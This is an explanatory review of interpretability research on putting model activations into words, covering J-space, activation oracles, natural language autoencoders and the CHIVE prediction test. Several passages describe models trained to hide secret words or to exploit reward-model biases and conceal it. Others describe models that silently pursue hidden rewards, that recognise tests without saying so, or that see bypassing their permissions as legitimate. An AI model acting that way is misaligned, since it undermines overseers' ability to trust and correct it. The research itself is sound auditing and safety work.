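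Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. Across the seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap.

The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured the gap again. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but the best single synonyms closed only 39%.

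One of the synonyms Gemma generated for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. An explanation can therefore mislead readers even when it uses a familiar English word, because the word can have a meaning for the model that they would not guess.

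A description can also pass this test without being accurate. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning incomplete or incoherent answers, often with missing words. This description closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did. However, a person who read it would not learn to expect answers that are complete and coherent but wrong.

All seven concepts were human ones with ordinary names, so these results provide little evidence about concepts that only machines have. Both papers evaluate new words mainly by their effect on models. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim note that it is possible to refer to a concept without understanding it.

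### How much of its state a model can report

Even when a concept has a word, a model may be unable to report how it used the concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, argues that Claude models can report only a small part of their internal state and use that same part for flexible reasoning.

To find this part, the researchers measured how a tiny change to an activation affects what the model is likely to say, at that point or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, and an activation's score along the direction shows how strongly it disposes the model to say that token:

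score for a token = v · h, where v is the token's row of W_U J

Here h is the activation, the matrix J holds the average effect of changes in h on the final layer, and W_U turns the final layer's activations into scores for tokens. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. Only about 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and the researchers call the activations built from such small sets the J-space. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

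The researchers then split the representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and swapped one concept for another using only one part at a time. In one test, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and named it. A swap succeeded if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. In the other, the model had to work out an unstated step, such as "spider" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A swap succeeded if the answer that fitted the new concept became the most likely one. The table gives the share of swaps that succeeded.

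| Test | Swap inside the J-space | Swap outside it | Swap outside it, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Reasoning through an unstated step | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The result in the first row comes partly from the method, since the researchers chose the directions for their effect on what the model says. The second row is stronger evidence because the unstated step never appears in the answer.

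Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Claude also broke lines at about the right width without any sign of a character count in the J-space. The count appeared there when the researchers asked for it.

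Information outside the J-space may still have a word for it. The character count does, and much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and it sometimes gives lists of words that nobody can interpret. The 10% figure describes what this tool can find, and people may be able to put a larger share of a model's concepts into words.

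The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. In this theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that other processes can use. The experiments support the comparison best where they test how the model uses information. For example, replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The J-space also has limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point.

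The comparison is weaker for how the two systems work. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals that loop back, whereas information passes through a language model's layers once for each token. The researchers found no clearly separate specialised processes in the model, and they are unsure whether information enters the J-space as abruptly as the theory says it enters awareness. People also think in images, which the lens cannot find because it detects only words. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They are not entirely independent, since Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions.

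### Whether ordinary words are enough

One view is that people can learn machine concepts, and another is that any explanation in existing words will lose something. Both could be true, since the grandmasters seem to have learned from examples rather than words.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, even if only at great length. Without a new word, though, people would lack a short name that they could combine with other words, as "house" gives "houseboat" and "courthouse". A poor description of a concept also doesn't show that English is unable to describe it. One of the seven trained words made Gemma use the word "like" very often. That is easy to say in English, yet Gemma's own description of the trained word closed only 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed 103%.

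The evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from four exceptional players of a game with clear winners. Kim points out that even good experts disagree in fields such as medicine, so it is harder to decide whom to teach and to check that they have learned something true. The grandmasters failed to learn some of the concepts, and Kim thinks others may be beyond human intelligence. She concludes that people will have to choose which machine concepts are worth trying to learn.

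A better test would be to teach the same machine concept to three groups, one with a written description, one with examples and one with random positions, and then compare the groups on new cases. If the description worked as well as the examples, there would be less need for new words.

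## Translating activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens produces single tokens, and a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that somebody still has to label. A sentence can express more than either, for example that the user seems to be a Russian speaker writing in English. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take another model's activation as input and describe it in English.

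### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher inserts an activation into the oracle's prompt, where a word would normally go, and asks something like "What language is this text in?" In one example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model had learned to make users guess the word "tree" without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle revealed both the goal and the secret word from the model's activations.

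Oracles learn from questions with known answers. Some are about instructions the model had received, some are about whether a text has a property such as positive sentiment, and others are about which words came before or after the activation. An online post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, says that about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples were about these surrounding words.

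Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer. They usually don't know whether a model suspects it is being tested, so they have to hope that what the oracle learned from easier questions carries over. The conference paper *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and made up details when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation. The oracles had mostly been trained to recover nearby text, so they could work out that text and answer from it without using anything deeper in the activation.

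The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian may guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), does not need questions or known answers.

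### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description, usually four or five short snippets. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and calculates an activation from it. With h for the original activation and ĥ for the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise the squared error:

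error = Σ (h_j − ĥ_j)²

This is the same reconstruction error as in a sparse autoencoder, but an NLA passes the information through English text instead of a list of feature strengths.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how well this works as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

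Suppose a model produced only two activations, (4, 0) for a text about birds and (0, 4) for a text about tools. Their mean is (2, 2), and guessing the mean would give a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8 for each text. If the reconstructor produces (3, 1) for the birds and (1, 3) for the tools, its squared error is 1² + 1² = 2 for each text, and the fraction is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Perfect reconstruction would give 1, and always guessing the mean would give 0. A score of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

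An unmodified copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one, so training begins with summaries. The researchers cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This stage, called a warm start, typically brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

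The two models then train together. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the last two and less likely to write ones like the first two. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its parameters to bring its output closer to the original activation. The finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8.

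The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text is readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore add a penalty, called a Kullback–Leibler divergence, that measures how far the verbaliser's next-token probabilities have moved since the warm start.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. Writing quality still declined steadily during training, since nothing rewarded it.

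NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Changing a rhyme

Earlier research had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its activations already represented "rabbit" before it started the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6 and used an NLA to describe the activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

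To test whether this reflected a plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned each version into an activation, and subtracting the original activation from the edited one gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. For example, if the original activation were (3, 1) and the edited one (1, 3), the direction would be (−2, 2). Subtracting also cancels any error that the two reconstructions share.

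The researchers then added this direction to Claude's activation at the line break. With enough of it added, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had found the plan.

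The result shows that the description picked out something that can influence the rhyme. However, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction may simply have made Claude more likely to write that word, whether or not it had a plan. Another experiment addressed this problem by using an edit that contained no answer for Claude to repeat. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction, Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. But Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and did not seem to appear in the publicly available version of the model.

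### Tracing replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, Claude replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" doesn't seem to explain the switch, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In all five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before Claude used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

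Claude seemed fixated on the idea that the user's native language was not English. The researchers suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated a foreign message into English but left the reply in the original language. Training on such examples would encourage a model to look for faint signs of a user's native language. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

The NLA was useful here because its descriptions suggested where to look. The descriptions did not prove anything themselves, and the evidence came from the training data. An activation oracle would have been less helpful, because the researchers would have had to think to ask about the user's native language first.

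### How much of the text is false

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example from the rhyming experiment, in which a description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" even though they appeared nowhere in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. False claims were common throughout training, at a roughly constant rate.

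*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model divided each description into separate claims and checked whether the source text supported them. In another test, the model read only the description and had to pick the true continuation of the source text from ten options.

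| Model the NLA describes | Claims that the source contradicted or did not support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can therefore carry a lot of information about an activation even if most of its claims have no support in the text. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description included the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader would correctly learn that the passage was about somebody's real name.

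The percentages in the table probably overstate how many claims are false. A description may correctly report what the model expects to come next, or how it is reasoning, but the claim could count as unsupported because the source text doesn't state it. The percentages also come from smaller models than the Claude models in the original study. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the original study the rate stayed flat, and it isn't clear whether the models or the measurement methods account for the difference. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding true ones near the end of training.

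Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes rather than trust individual claims. They give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, because they found recurring claims were more likely to be true. In the Russian case, a reader who followed this advice would take the repeated references to Russian seriously and ignore a street name that appeared once.

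### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description that makes no mistakes about the text might still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a description that contains two claims. The first is that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score.

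The same could happen with the bird text in the earlier example. Suppose the reconstructor produces (3, 1) both from "a text about birds" and from "a text about birds that the model plans to misquote". Both descriptions have an error of 2, so training doesn't penalise the verbaliser for including the false claim about misquoting. Changing the activation and watching what the model does would be a better test, because the two descriptions imply different behaviour.

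Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that true descriptions produce better reconstructions. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what an activation does. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim. They argue that the reconstructor is responding to how close a claim is to the text's subject, and that deleting true claims increases the error more because they tend to be closest.

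In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether reconstruction depends on the specific claims in an NLA's descriptions by making individual claims false. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims had a detectable effect. The true share is probably higher because the test lacks sensitivity; a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but got much worse when the content words were hidden, which suggests that it depends mainly on the gist.

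Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct description was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on these statements much less when it read the same text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their much larger NLAs, so private codes may be a risk of the method that their warm start and penalty have so far limited.

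*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared two tasks that are easy to confuse: identifying which activation a description belongs to, and telling a true description of an activation from a false one. The judge was the NLA's own reconstructor, which had access to the real activation. This should give it an advantage over a human reader, who cannot compare a description with the activation directly.

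The identification task compared each activation's own description with descriptions of activations from other conversations. Its own description was the better match in all 320 comparisons. In the other task, a language model changed one claim in each description, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original was a better match than the altered version in only 60.2% of comparisons, and with just 35 conversations the 95% interval was 47% to 73%, which includes chance. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between activations, by an average of only 0.06 degrees. Using the description of a different conversation increased it by about 24 degrees.

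The second result is weaker because Denamganaï treated the NLA's original descriptions as true. Lek and colleagues found that more than 90% of the claims in a released NLA's descriptions of the same type of model were unsupported or contradicted, so some of Denamganaï's comparisons may have been between two false claims. Even a perfect judge would then have had no reason to prefer the original. Denamganaï's study does show that changing one word has almost no effect on reconstruction, which agrees with Dingeto's finding. But it tested only claims about the conversation, and nobody knows whether claims about a model's plans would do better or worse.

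### What the independent checks settle

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that reconstruction alone does not prove a description true, so they treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence. In one case, they gave Claude a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result.

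The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, a map of how features contribute to a particular output. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the question, and that this feature influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The graph independently supports the main part of the NLA's account. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

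It is harder to check whether a model believes it is being tested, because nobody can observe the belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted Claude as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Claude counted as aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned being tested. It also counted as aware in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

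The researchers then tried to change the belief by adding or subtracting a direction that represented being tested, and the measure rose or fell as expected. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show Claude distinguishing tests from ordinary use in some way, but deny that they show a belief. An activation that represented artificial-sounding prompts, or the usual format of benchmark questions, would respond to the same changes in the same way. They have a similar doubt about the experiment with odd numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" affected Claude's answer, but the activation might have represented the instructions rather than a belief about what would earn a reward.

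This matters most in the cases NLAs are supposed to help with. When Claude replied in Russian, researchers could look for faulty training data, but they may have nothing comparable to check if an NLA suggests that a model has a hidden goal. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting claims about what identifies an activation separately from claims about what it does, and publishing the rate of false statements about the text as a rough minimum for the error rate elsewhere. They also suggest testing a sample of the claims about what activations do. Researchers could edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as in the rhyming experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

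### Describing the difference between two activations

Researchers can subtract one activation from another to create a case where they know what a good description should include. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) starts with analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The researchers combined the activations for three words and gave the result to NLAs trained only on single activations.

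At the most informative position, 80–87% of the descriptions named the fourth word, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the fourth word even more often, 91–95% of the time, so the NLAs were not just naming an added word and then something related to it. In this test, the verbalisers were responding to the content of the activation, and they correctly described something that no source text contained.

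The researchers then compared models before and after further training. They used 80 retrained versions of four models, each trained to conceal a secret word, as in the Taboo example. They gave each retrained version and its original the same neutral prompt. Descriptions of how the two models' activations differed revealed the secret word for most of the 80 versions. The clearest signs came from tokens that precede the user's message, so nobody had to ask the model anything.

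Some of these successes were misleading because the NLAs often wrote "book" whatever the secret word was. Finding "book" in a description was therefore weak evidence that it was the secret word. An NLA may repeat a word because it tends to use that word anyway, so repetition is not always a sign that a description is true.

Training the NLAs on differences helped much more for Qwen2.5-7B than for Gemma-3-12B. On models that the NLA had not trained on, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. Secret words are also an easy target because a description either contains them or doesn't. When retraining had given a model a broader tendency, such as giving risky financial advice, the NLAs did worse on average than the best existing method for comparing models. Their descriptions mentioned the subject in passing but said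 more about the style and format of the text.

### Concepts of more than one word

Another approach keeps the short, checkable output of a lens but allows phrases. The Jacobian lens might find "black" in an activation without showing whether the model is thinking of a black hole or black coffee. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces the Concept Lens to tell such phrases apart.

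The method first takes tokens that the lens ranks highly and has the model complete each one as a concept, given the original text. For example, "Black" might become "black hole". It then puts each candidate into a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. The activations from that sentence give a direction for the whole phrase. Finally, the method ranks the candidates by how closely their directions match the original activation.

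To test the method, the researchers wrote 2,400 incomplete sentences that required an unstated concept to complete. In one, a model had to think of a black hole to name the event horizon. Across five models, the method ranked the right concept in its top ten for 36.6% of the sentences with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with a newer variant. An older method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts did so for 21.7%.

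The researchers also replaced one concept's direction with another's. The answer that fitted the new concept then ranked among the model's ten most likely tokens in 28–61% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with less than 5% for random directions. Like the edited rhyme, this is evidence that the directions can affect what the model does.

The method can also reveal something that the model's answer leaves out. Llama-3.1-8B was given two versions of a logic puzzle, one of which contradicted itself, and answered both by saying that Noor was the youngest. The top-ranked concept was "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the other. The method uses the text to propose candidate concepts, so the contradiction might have come from the text and not from the activation. However, in a separate test that kept the candidates fixed,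 changing only the activation changed which concept ranked highest.

Most failures occurred because the right concept was missing from the list of candidates. When the researchers added it, the method ranked it in the top ten 80–99% of the time. However, the method can't find a concept that the model has no phrase for.

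## Do readings of a model's internal state predict what it does?

A correct explanation of why a model did something should help a reader predict what the model would do if the input changed. If a tool indicates that a model recommended a hotel because the guest mentioned a dog, the reader would expect a different recommendation for a guest without a dog. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. They can test it by changing the prompt or the activations and comparing the result with the prediction.

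### Swapping Texas for California

The strictest test is to change part of the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. The earlier example in which Claude named Sacramento instead of Austin comes from such a test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had memorised the capital of the state containing Dallas or had first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

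To find out, the researchers built a substitute for Claude in which 30 million features, many of them readable, replace most of its neurons. They then drew an attribution graph of the features behind the answer, which showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut. They traced the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the real Claude and activated the California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

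Suppressing the Dallas features without adding anything made Claude name other state capitals. The swap is better evidence, because damaging any of many parts of a model could change its answer, but few changes would produce the exact answer the explanation predicts.

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding one of these graphs took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying result for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

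The graphs also describe the substitute, which doesn't match Claude perfectly. The researchers add correction terms to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. The substitute also copies Claude's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about Claude. The method for editing features guarantees some of the effects the graph predicts on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in Claude's output.

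### Testing explanations with edited prompts

Editing a prompt takes much less work than tracing a graph, and an AI agent can do it thousands of times. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour and investigates its causes. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most taken from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour and makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting new responses after each edit to see how often the behaviour recurs.

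In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
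|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the inputs "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename the inputs "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename the inputs "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the inputs do | 73% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |

Gemma apparently relied more on the names "max" and "min", which suggest the ends of a range, than on the arithmetic. The surrounding code made little difference.

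Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. Each question gives a behaviour, an edit, and the claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

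Each AI predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Predictors could read activations but not change them, because that would come close to running the experiment. A predictor's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

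| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Predictions got no better when the researchers varied how often Opus could consult the tools and how many tokens it could read about, or when they had another Claude model work overnight on improving the instructions.

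### Why the tools didn't help

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. The outputs almost never included the information it lacked, which was whether one caused the other. A language model found an NLA description that explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims about Gemma.

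Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But when Karvonen and colleagues combined these clues with predictions from the conversation alone, the score rose by only 0.001.

Seeing no sign of a cause also made predictors more likely to conclude that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims but rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so these changes roughly cancelled out.

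Some descriptions were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc" because that name appeared elsewhere in the prompt as a default setting. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing it eliminated the behaviour. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that NLA descriptions get general topics right about 64% of the time, but specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time.

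Better tools might find the missing causal links, but activations may not contain them. An activation records what the model computed for one prompt. How the model would respond to a different prompt depends on its weights, which none of these tools examines directly.

There is also a mathematical reason why a good reader may gain little. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal reader who knows exactly how a model's inputs and outputs relate to the right decision. They prove that if an explanation is a function of the input and output, then for this reader:

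best score with input, output and explanation = best score with input and output

Real readers don't have this knowledge, so an explanation can still help them by pointing out something they would miss. Readers who are better at interpreting the conversation miss less, so an explanation has less to add for them.

### When nobody can run the experiment

Anyone with access to Gemma could answer CHIVE's questions by editing the prompt and looking at the responses. In a post about the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers argues that the tools are more likely to be useful where such tests are impractical. For example, researchers may want to know whether a model refrained from killing someone in a simulation because it recognised a test. They would need a version so realistic that the model didn't recognise it as a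 test, which is very hard to build. Another example is an answer with a flaw that the model knows about but people can't detect.

CHIVE doesn't test such cases directly, but it weakens the argument for trusting the tools there. Anthropic uses similar tools in its reports on new models, which say, for example, that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The post points out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it seen doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim about what it would do in a different situation. It recommends treating such claims as suggestive, and separating what the tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the conversation.

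NLAs might still be useful for suggesting explanations that researchers can then check, as with Claude's replies in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues question this use too. They described four behaviours from the original NLA study to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked each for five possible explanations. For every behaviour, the cause that the NLA had helped to find was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.5 listed the faulty training data among its first three guesses in six of ten attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an explanation suggested by an NLA may be one that researchers could have guessed without it.

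### Finding a planted fault

The original NLA study includes a more favourable result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training began with invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

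The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models; noticing the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data, while those without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected the chocolate to reward models.

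This is an improvement, but the auditors with NLAs still failed in at least 85% of attempts. They also didn't find significantly more of the individual odd behaviours. When auditors could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

The audit also gave the NLA some advantages. The researchers trained it on activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured auditors with tools that provide it, although they checked the new rules against their own judgements of 22 reports.

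### Why planted faults are easier to find

A planted fault can make a model represent something that has no obvious connection with the conversation. If a user asks for an omelette recipe and the NLA's description mentions biases in reward models, the auditor has a clear lead. The same approach works on models trained to conceal a secret word. By contrast, the causes that CHIVE finds are usually ordinary parts of the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", and an NLA description that mentions them gives the predictor no new information. The predictor's main difficulty is deciding which of many visible details made the difference.

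The auditors also had more room to improve. Without tools, they almost always failed, while CHIVE's predictors already scored about 0.8. Karvonen and colleagues add that results on planted faults can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, so success on a planted fault may not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

### Hidden knowledge and misleading hints

Bazzani and Mossing tested which kinds of information NLAs can reveal, using NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. Three of the tests concerned latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but can't reliably report. Qwen had to identify a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. The researchers phrased each question in 32 ways and gave Qwen either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations while reading the text. Qwen did better with the descriptions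 for almost every phrasing.

The descriptions therefore let Qwen use information in its answers that it otherwise couldn't. A stronger reader would need them less. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, especially on historical period and native language.

Another test measured whether Opus could tell if a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen chose a wrong option on the last question, the researchers removed the square and asked again. They concluded that the hint had caused the error if Qwen then answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. Opus had to distinguish these cases using an NLA description of the activation at the last square. Like CHIVE, this tests whether a reading of one response can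 reveal what the model would have done with a different prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve the NLAs in three ways. They gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, added a weighted summary of activations from earlier tokens, and rewarded true claims during the last 50 steps of training. Rewarding true claims throughout training had made the descriptions vague. Together, the three changes improved most scores, but not those for hints or bloggers' ages.

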